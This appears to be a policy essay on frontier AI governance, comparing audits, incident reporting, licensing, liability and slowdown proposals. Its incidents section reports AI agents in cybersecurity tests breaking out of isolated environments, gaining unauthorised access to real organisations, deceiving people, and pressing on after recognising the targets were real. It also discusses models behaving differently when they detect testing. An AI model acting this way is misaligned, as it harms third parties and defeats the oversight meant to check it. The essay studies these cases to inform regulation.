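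Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what they find. The order is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before their own standards are due. An auditor can then check whether a company follows its rules but has no agreed basis for saying that the rules are too weak. This is why the campaigners who wrote to the Senate wanted the government to write the standards.

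The table shows how the four compare:

| Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Published summary | Method described in public framework | Required | Internal reviews |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Required | No dated commitment |
| Third-party audit or evaluation | Not required | Not required | In voluntary code, with exceptions | Promised |
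| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Summary, under voluntary code | Roadmap for controls |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Required | No dated commitment |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | No section of its own | Through a separate directive | No dated commitment |

No company in the United States has to let an outsider test a model before release. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). At the launch of an industry accord, the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow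 to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). A national testing requirement would need an act of Congress, and all three frontier AI bills now pending there would set up evaluations.

### What happened when the tests went wrong

In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking ability affected real systems outside the tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

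The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, grouped into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

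The third case involved a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people, which nobody had told the agents to do. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It found no resulting real-world harm, but several cases came close, and avoiding harm depended on someone being alert.

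The incidents are the best recent evidence that testing finds problems. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, and learned of it before anyone encountered it in ordinary use. The incidents also support the case for incident reporting. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, until another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

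Those disclosures may well have been voluntary. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so it could exclude a break-in that happens during a test and hurts nobody. A reporting law that leaves out such near misses would not cover the reports that proved most useful that summer. Several specialists in Uuk and colleagues' survey wanted near misses to count, citing aviation, though one warned that regulators could receive more reports than they could handle.

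The incidents also show that testing can itself be dangerous. Requiring tests before release makes sense if harm begins with release, but in these incidents it began in the laboratory. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents working inside a company or with privileged access, as well as from misuse of public models. The proposal to treat internal use of a model like a public release got only lukewarm support in 2023, with an average score of 1.0, but it looks more sensible now. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

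If governments make testing compulsory, they should therefore also set rules for the testers. AISI's security team caught the problem through general monitoring, after the agents had acted. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. But restricting internet access may make a model look less capable than it is. AISI had given its agents access because a real attacker would have it.

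### Why a passed test does not prove safety

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *f* of runs, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance that *n* runs in a row all look clean is:

(1 − f)^n

A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a hundred clean runs, the rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

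In AISI's exercise, nine of the ten bad runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 runs. Five of the seven models had no bad runs, but they made only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved 28% of the time would still have a 5% chance of having no bad runs in nine. Nine runs each is too few to show that those five models are safe, or even to say with confidence that they were all safer than Mythos 5.

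Rare failures are even harder to catch. Anthropic's six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of them. The failures clustered in a few faulty environments, so a tester might have missed them even with a much larger sample from other environments.

More test runs don't help if the model behaves differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. The usual fear is that a model will behave well because it is being watched, but Anthropic's incidents show that a model can also behave badly because it takes its surroundings to be simulated. In one incident, the model first wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then wrote that everything around it was simulated, and went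 ahead. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, while an older one carried on despite recognising the same thing.

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the runs in which a model never realised that the targets were real. It is less convincing for the older model, which worked out in all four of its runs that it was inside a real system, but this did not make it stop. Three incidents are also too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic acknowledges. AISI has the full records of its agents' runs and can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, so a regulator reading a summary of test results would have little chance of doing so.

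Tests can also miss an ability because the testers fail to bring it out. The model may need a better prompt, more time or a tool that the testers didn't supply, and a user may find the right combination months after release. Finding an ability is therefore more informative than failing to find it. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, it can break into such networks, but a failed attempt shows only that it didn't manage it this time, with these tools.

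### The objections

Companies object first to the cost, though the delay probably hurts them more than the auditor's fee. A competitor may release a better model while they wait 30 days for a government test. According to the consultancy EY, officials and companies raised concerns about innovation while the White House was drafting its June order. The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, and to hold all large companies to the same rules so that none gains by skipping the tests. But a revenue threshold would exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. Almost all the specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought the measures technically feasible, but that is little evidence that companies can afford them, especially since so few respondents came from industry.

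A more serious worry is that the auditor works for the company it audits. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. There is good evidence on this from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

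The experiment suggests that audits can change behaviour, and that who picks and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Governments could copy the design for AI fairly easily by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a pollution reading has a right answer that a second inspector can confirm the same day.

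There may also be too few competent evaluators. After the summer's incidents, both Anthropic and AISI turned to the same nonprofit, METR, for an independent review. The EU's code makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that such evaluators are scarce. Supporters of audits reply that a legal duty would create a market and draw people into the field, as financial reporting rules did for accountants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it. If audits become mandatory before there are enough evaluators, the first ones will probably be hurried and done by people who are still learning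 the job.

Outside evaluators can make mistakes too. Claude reached the internet from an outside firm's environment, and the firm and Anthropic share the blame for not checking. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular's response that the incidents only show the need for rigorous testing. Irregular sells tests and so has an interest in saying this, but AISI, which doesn't sell them, drew much the same conclusion and kept testing under tighter controls.

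The last objection is that a certificate can do harm by making people careless. A hospital that would have tried out an AI agent cautiously might give it access to patient records because it had "passed an independent audit", even though the audit covered only biological weapons. Some specialists in the 2024 survey said that audits alone may not be enough for complex or long-term risks, and that evaluators lack standard methods. The danger shrinks if auditors have to publish which abilities they tested, how many runs they made, what access they had and which safeguards were switched on. The hospital could then see that nobody had tested the agent on anything resembling hospital work.

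## Should a regulator be able to block a model, and should developers pay for harm?

When a test suggests that a model is dangerous, the company that built it usually decides whether to release it. Licensing would give that decision to a public authority, while liability would leave it with the company but make the company pay if the model hurts someone. A single law can include both licensing and liability.

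### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to specify what triggers it, such as the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, or a test result showing a particular ability. It also has to specify when the company needs permission. Requiring a licence before training lets officials stop a model from being built, but they have to decide based on a forecast of what it will do. If the company needs a licence only for release, officials can examine the finished model, but the company's staff may already have been using it for months.

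The company would then apply, submitting its test results, a description of its safeguards and evidence that the model is hard to steal. Evaluators would check these claims, and an official such as the commerce secretary would decide. After a refusal, the company could add safeguards and apply again, ask to release the model to a few vetted customers, or go to court. The refused model would still be on the company's servers, so the authority would also need some control over internal use and security.

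A licence requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, while a power to block requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. Suppose evaluators spend a month on a new model and can't tell whether it would help a novice build a biological weapon. The model would stay off the market under a licence but go on sale under a power to block. Inconclusive tests are common, so this difference could matter more than the exact wording of the safety standard.

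A power to block can also be very narrow. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In the example above, officials would struggle to show an imminent risk.

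The United States already has something close to licensing in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalising government approval for public releases. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", so OpenAI evidently hadn't wanted it. But under an informal request, a company has no legal standard to meet and no refusal to appeal, and the public has no assurance that the next company will agree.

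### How liability differs

Liability applies after harm, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a model is safe. A court decides who should pay for a particular injury. The main choice is between negligence, where a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, where it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that maintains computer networks. The agent has a 15% chance of straying into a hospital's system and deleting records, which would cost the hospital $10 million. An extra round of testing would cut the chance to 5%, reducing the expected harm by $1 million (10% of $10 million). The company skips the test, and the accident happens.

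Under negligence, a court might compare the cost of the test with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the test cost $500,000, skipping it was careless and the company pays, but if it cost $2 million, skipping it was reasonable and the hospital bears the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays $10 million in both cases, and the hospital only has to prove that the agent caused the damage.

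Strict liability wouldn't persuade the company to buy the $2 million test, because the company's damages would average only $1.5 million (15% of $10 million) without it. But it could persuade the company not to release the agent. If the release would earn $1 million before damages, the company would expect to lose money on it. Under negligence, the company could release the agent without the test and keep the profit. Under strict liability, the court also wouldn't have to work out what a test would have found, which is useful when even specialists disagree about how to test a model.

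Product liability usually falls between the two, since the injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this approach to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk completely, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage.

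The economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation in general terms in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, which is probably true of AI developers. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or could escape being sued. Both conditions could apply to AI. For example, a developer could escape being sued over a cyberattack because the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use liability and regulation together.

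Supporters of liability have tried to fix these weaknesses. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award extra damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had money. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. However, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which requires the expert judgement that liability was supposed to avoid.

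After the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, US state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Liability has since come up again in Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would combine a duty of care, the legal basis for most negligence claims, with a power to block unsafe models. A House Democrat later published draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

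Legal action can also be a way to stop a model. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Florida succeeded, it could impose on OpenAI something like the licence that Congress has not yet agreed to require of all developers.

### What specialists have said

In the summer of 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked American computer science professors who should regulate AI. It ran the survey for the news site Axios and Syracuse University, and heard from 213 professors at 65 of the country's top 100 computer science programmes. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* gives the results:

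| Best way to regulate AI | Share of professors |
|---|---|
| A new federal "Department of AI" | 37% |
| A global organisation or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| The White House | 4% |
| The private sector | 3% |
| AI cannot be regulated | 14% |
| AI should not be regulated | 3% |

The headline's 59% majority combines the top two answers, which are rather different ideas, and neither had a majority by itself. The professors also didn't say what powers the new body should have. A Department of AI could license every large model, or it could only collect and publish incident reports. The survey shows that few professors in 2023 wanted to leave regulation to the companies, and that about one in six thought AI couldn't or shouldn't be regulated, but it doesn't show how many favoured licensing. It also predates today's AI agents and the incidents of 2026.

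A European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), addresses the question a little more directly. It used a Policy Delphi, a type of Delphi study that maps disagreements instead of seeking consensus. The researchers invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions in spring 2024. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in all, or 14% of those invited.

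The panel agreed most strongly about enforcement. In the second round, 80% disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and 84% rated money and staff for enforcers as important to keeping the AI Act useful as technology changes, a higher share than for any other option. In the first round, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

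Respondents were divided over severely restricting larger and more capable models for safety reasons. Of the 21 who answered, ten called such restrictions desirable, five called them undesirable and six were neutral. Only three of 22 thought them likely within a few years. The question about severe restrictions is the study's closest to licensing, but it isn't very close. A licence that most applicants obtained within two weeks would hardly be a severe restriction, so a person could favour licensing and still call severe restrictions undesirable.

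Participants showed less interest in liability. Only two of 22 put unclear liability for AI harms among the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, while 12 chose the power of the largest US companies and the threat of regulatory capture. The published averages imply that 12 of 19 wanted the EU to focus on updating existing laws rather than writing new ones such as the proposed AI Liability Directive. Some still called the directive an important addition. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

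With only 29 participants, one or two different people could have changed any of the closer results. Just three worked in industry, which Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Several distrusted self-regulation because they had seen it fail. One said that companies in Britain had promised early access for testing and then not provided it.

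Neither survey included a question on whether developers should need permission to release a model or should pay for harm without proof of fault. In 2026, 93% of the security practitioners surveyed favoured some kind of regulation, but they were choosing among federal and sector rules, and could pick any of these without wanting a licence. Advocates who cite these figures as expert support for licensing therefore overstate the evidence.

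### The three bills in Congress

Each of the three frontier AI bills pending in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues shows where they differ:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No general licence | Required | No general licence, but models must meet government standards |
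| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | No new regime described | No new regime described | Developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on capability growth | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator could require them |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, although only the MONITOR Act would create a full licence. Their ranking is reasonable, because how strict a licence is depends on the test for getting one. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set the safety standards and do the testing. Its evaluators would also examine models before companies used them internally, which is earlier than a licence for release would apply.

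The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems closer to strict liability than to negligence, since it depends on what the model did rather than how careless the developer was. It would probably cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Without such a rule, victims can still sue under existing state law, but they may have to prove that the developer was careless.

Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would lack the evaluators who might identify one. Sara Jacobs's office describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so it wouldn't work as a temporary licence.

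The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the bills now pending would override stronger state laws. A company might therefore need federal approval and still face a stricter rule in California, which would frustrate companies but protect residents if the federal regulator turned out to be weak.

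None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

### The case against

Critics of licensing fear that large companies would use it to keep out rivals. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can get through an approval process that would put a start-up out of business. Large companies can also use their influence to weaken the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws and let companies pay their own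 evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Supporters reply that companies already have great influence when regulation consists of private requests from the White House. A licensing law would at least make the standards public, so rivals and courts could challenge them. This reply addresses the worry about secrecy better than the one about cost. Liability is harder for an industry to capture because thousands of judges and juries apply it, though a company can still lobby for immunity or a cap on damages.

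Thresholds would give small developers some protection. The predecessor of the FRONTIER Act would have applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, said it focused on only a handful of companies, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A threshold based on spending would also cover a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product, which a revenue threshold would miss.

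Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A licence can require a company to monitor its customers, but nobody can monitor a model that strangers run on their own computers, so requiring monitoring would in effect ban open release. Liability causes a similar problem if the original developer has to pay for what a stranger does after removing the safeguards. A law could hold developers liable only for misuse they should have foreseen, and require licences only for models with the most dangerous abilities. This would leave most open models unrestricted, but not the most capable ones. A national licence also wouldn't stop people from downloading a model released abroad.

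Another objection is that regulators don't know enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on one blueprint for frontier AI, argued that the strength of an approval requirement depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's staff and tools. If the centre can't keep up, it has to approve models without understanding them or delay them needlessly. The institute added that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, instead wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

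Both views are plausible, but the institute makes more sense with so few developers. Assessing five companies that release a few major models a year would take only dozens of expert evaluators, and fees could pay their salaries. A private market would make more sense if hundreds of companies needed assessments. Even then, somebody in government would have to know enough to tell a good verifier from a lenient one.

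Thresholds can also become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, far below a threshold that had seemed strict in 2026. The law would then miss dangerous models while still covering large ones that had become ordinary.

One remedy is to let the regulator change the threshold without a new law. In the European study, 78% rated this sort of updating as important for keeping the AI Act useful. Another remedy is to define the danger itself. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined it, as SB 53 does, by the deaths, serious injuries or damage that a single incident could cause. That definition won't become outdated when computers improve, but a company can only estimate how many people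 a model might hurt, whereas it can count its computing operations before training starts. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models to examine, then use the results to decide which to restrict.

### What drugs and aircraft show

Some participants in the European study suggested high standards for AI like those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The best-known example in favor of this system is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Her early objections concerned weak data and possible nerve damage, not birth defects. Because the company had to prove the drug was safe, the delay protected people from a harm that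 nobody at the agency had yet identified.

Requiring approval can also keep useful products off the market. After a 1962 law required companies to prove that drugs worked, the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman attributed most of the fall to the law, though others have disputed how much of it the law caused. Patients who go without a useful drug are harder to count than patients whom a bad drug injures, so an agency may be too cautious without anyone noticing, and an AI regulator would face the same risk.

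The comparison with drugs is weakest on measurement. A drug company tests one product for a particular disease and compares patients who took it with patients who didn't. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its abilities can change when somebody gives it new tools. The FDA's history supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't show that an AI developer could meet that burden with today's tests.

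The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can happen when a regulator depends on a company's own experts. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, whose software could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Certification had not caught the problem, even though aircraft are much better understood than AI models and the agency had decades of experience.

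After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the fleet within days. They could similarly shut down an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Mistakes in licensing open-weight models would therefore be harder to correct than mistakes in certifying aircraft, which is a reason to examine those models more strictly before release.

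American drug law also shows that licensing and liability can coexist. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a patient's lawsuit over inadequate warnings. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had ruled that federal approval did block many lawsuits over the riskiest medical devices, largely because the two statutes were worded differently. If an AI licensing law didn't say whether people could still sue an approved developer, the courts would have to decide.

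## Should AI development be slowed, paused or stopped?

Licensing and liability deal with one model at a time, while proposals to slow AI deal with the whole field. Polls and headlines often merge four such proposals:

- A temporary pause would stop the training of more powerful models for a fixed period.
- Pacing would let training continue but limit how fast models improve.
- A conditional ban would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, until it satisfied certain conditions.
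- Building the means to slow down would leave the current speed alone and give governments tools to reduce it later.

A poll about "slowing or stopping" AI would group Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours pacing AI development but not pausing it, with people who want to shut Anthropic down.

### What each letter and plan asks for

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major lab paused. Amodei now writes that the idea made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have learned little from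 them about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. This is a fair point about research but less fair about the letter as a whole, since the signatories also wanted time for governments to write rules, which takes years however capable the models are.

In October 2025 the same institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement sets no end date and doesn't define broad consensus, so signatories could expect anything from a five-year ban to a permanent one.

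*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter from AI company employees, is much milder. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,171 signatures at first and 1,386 by September. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

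Some signatories added comments, which gave quite different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies to coordinate and slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter makes it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the problem statement but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

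Also in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed pacing AI development to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan recommends "an international deal between all major world powers", with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep building stronger models, but slowly, and would disclose everything about their work except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Co-author Thomas Larsen wants the approach to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

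In September, Amodei wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The essay states that pacing does not mean halting training. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar limits with authoritarian ones.

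In November Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones. This limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

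The faster companies build models, the more a 60-day wait would slow the field. If a company takes 180 days to build each generation, the wait adds at most a third, and less if engineers use the time to prepare the next model with older tools. If automated research cut the building time to 20 days, the same wait would quadruple the time per generation to 80 days. So the rule would slow development only a little at first, but a lot during the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears. A company might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger".

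The proposals differ in what they restrict and for how long:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
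| AI Futures Project plan (July 2026) | The speed of progress towards superintelligence | Around 2040 |
| Amodei's speed limit (November 2026) | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days after each such model |

### What specialists say about speed

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, researchers chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current pace and 38% faster progress. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, 15.6% chose "much faster", three times the share who chose "much slower".

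Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. This removes the fear that a rival will get ahead, the main reason people give for not slowing down. Some of the 35% might therefore have opposed a slowdown by their own country alone.

In a later University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, about four in ten disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Researchers were more likely to favour fast development if they thought it was inevitable that AI would match people across most mental tasks, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Disagreeing with the survey's statement is a weak form of caution, because anyone content with the current pace would also disagree.

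A few months before the Superintelligence Statement, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a 2025 report. About 70% opposed halting research on AGI until there was a way to fully control it. This is the closest thing to a test of support for the statement. The statement concerns a stronger kind of AI, so some of the 70% could have signed it, but the result makes a consensus for prohibition seem unlikely.

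Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A rise from 35% would be plausible after the escapes and break-ins of the summer. But the original survey is hard to trace, so its sample, response rate and exact wording are unclear. "More than half" could mean 13 people out of 25 or 1,300 out of 2,500, and "slowing or stopping" groups people who want a 60-day wait with people who want a ban. The figure is very weak evidence until the full results are available. Asking a new sample the 2023 question would show more reliably whether opinion has changed.

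American security practitioners are divided over how to weigh speed against safety. Of the 111 whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The gap between the last two groups is about three people, too small to show which view is more common. Only 10% would give priority to highly autonomous general-purpose systems, the kind that most worries advocates of pacing.

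The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* also reports that 61% of respondents to the same survey put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. Taken literally, a majority thought the risk was too high to keep racing, yet only about half as many leaned towards safety over speed. Perhaps some of the 61% hoped to reduce the risk while keeping the lead, or the threshold question confused them. The survey also closed before the public learned of the summer's incidents, so practitioners might answer differently now.

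*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts expect about five times as much risk of a deadly AI catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill 10% of the world's population, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

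Slowing AI would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths, because the rapid world has much stronger AI by 2030 than the slow one, and the danger might come from that strength. If the slow world reaches the same level in 2040, it may face much of the same danger then.

### Could automated AI research outrun oversight?

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand and control the results. It also argues that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, so they need to coordinate and must first build the tools to do it.

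Part of the worry about oversight is that new models may arrive faster than outside evaluators can study them. Suppose evaluators need four months to study a model, and each model takes three-quarters as long to build as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes four and a half and the third less than three and a half. From the third model on, each one arrives before the evaluators have finished studying its predecessor.

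AI developers report that AI is already speeding up their work. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. OpenAI announced in September that it had created an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

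Outsiders have less direct evidence. For *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, asked a publicly available AI system to train as large a language model as it could. The system did so from a single prompt, then tested various improvements at Conitzer's request. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, because an ordinary user gets little computing power. The exercise suggests that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model, but it doesn't show that AI can design a better successor.

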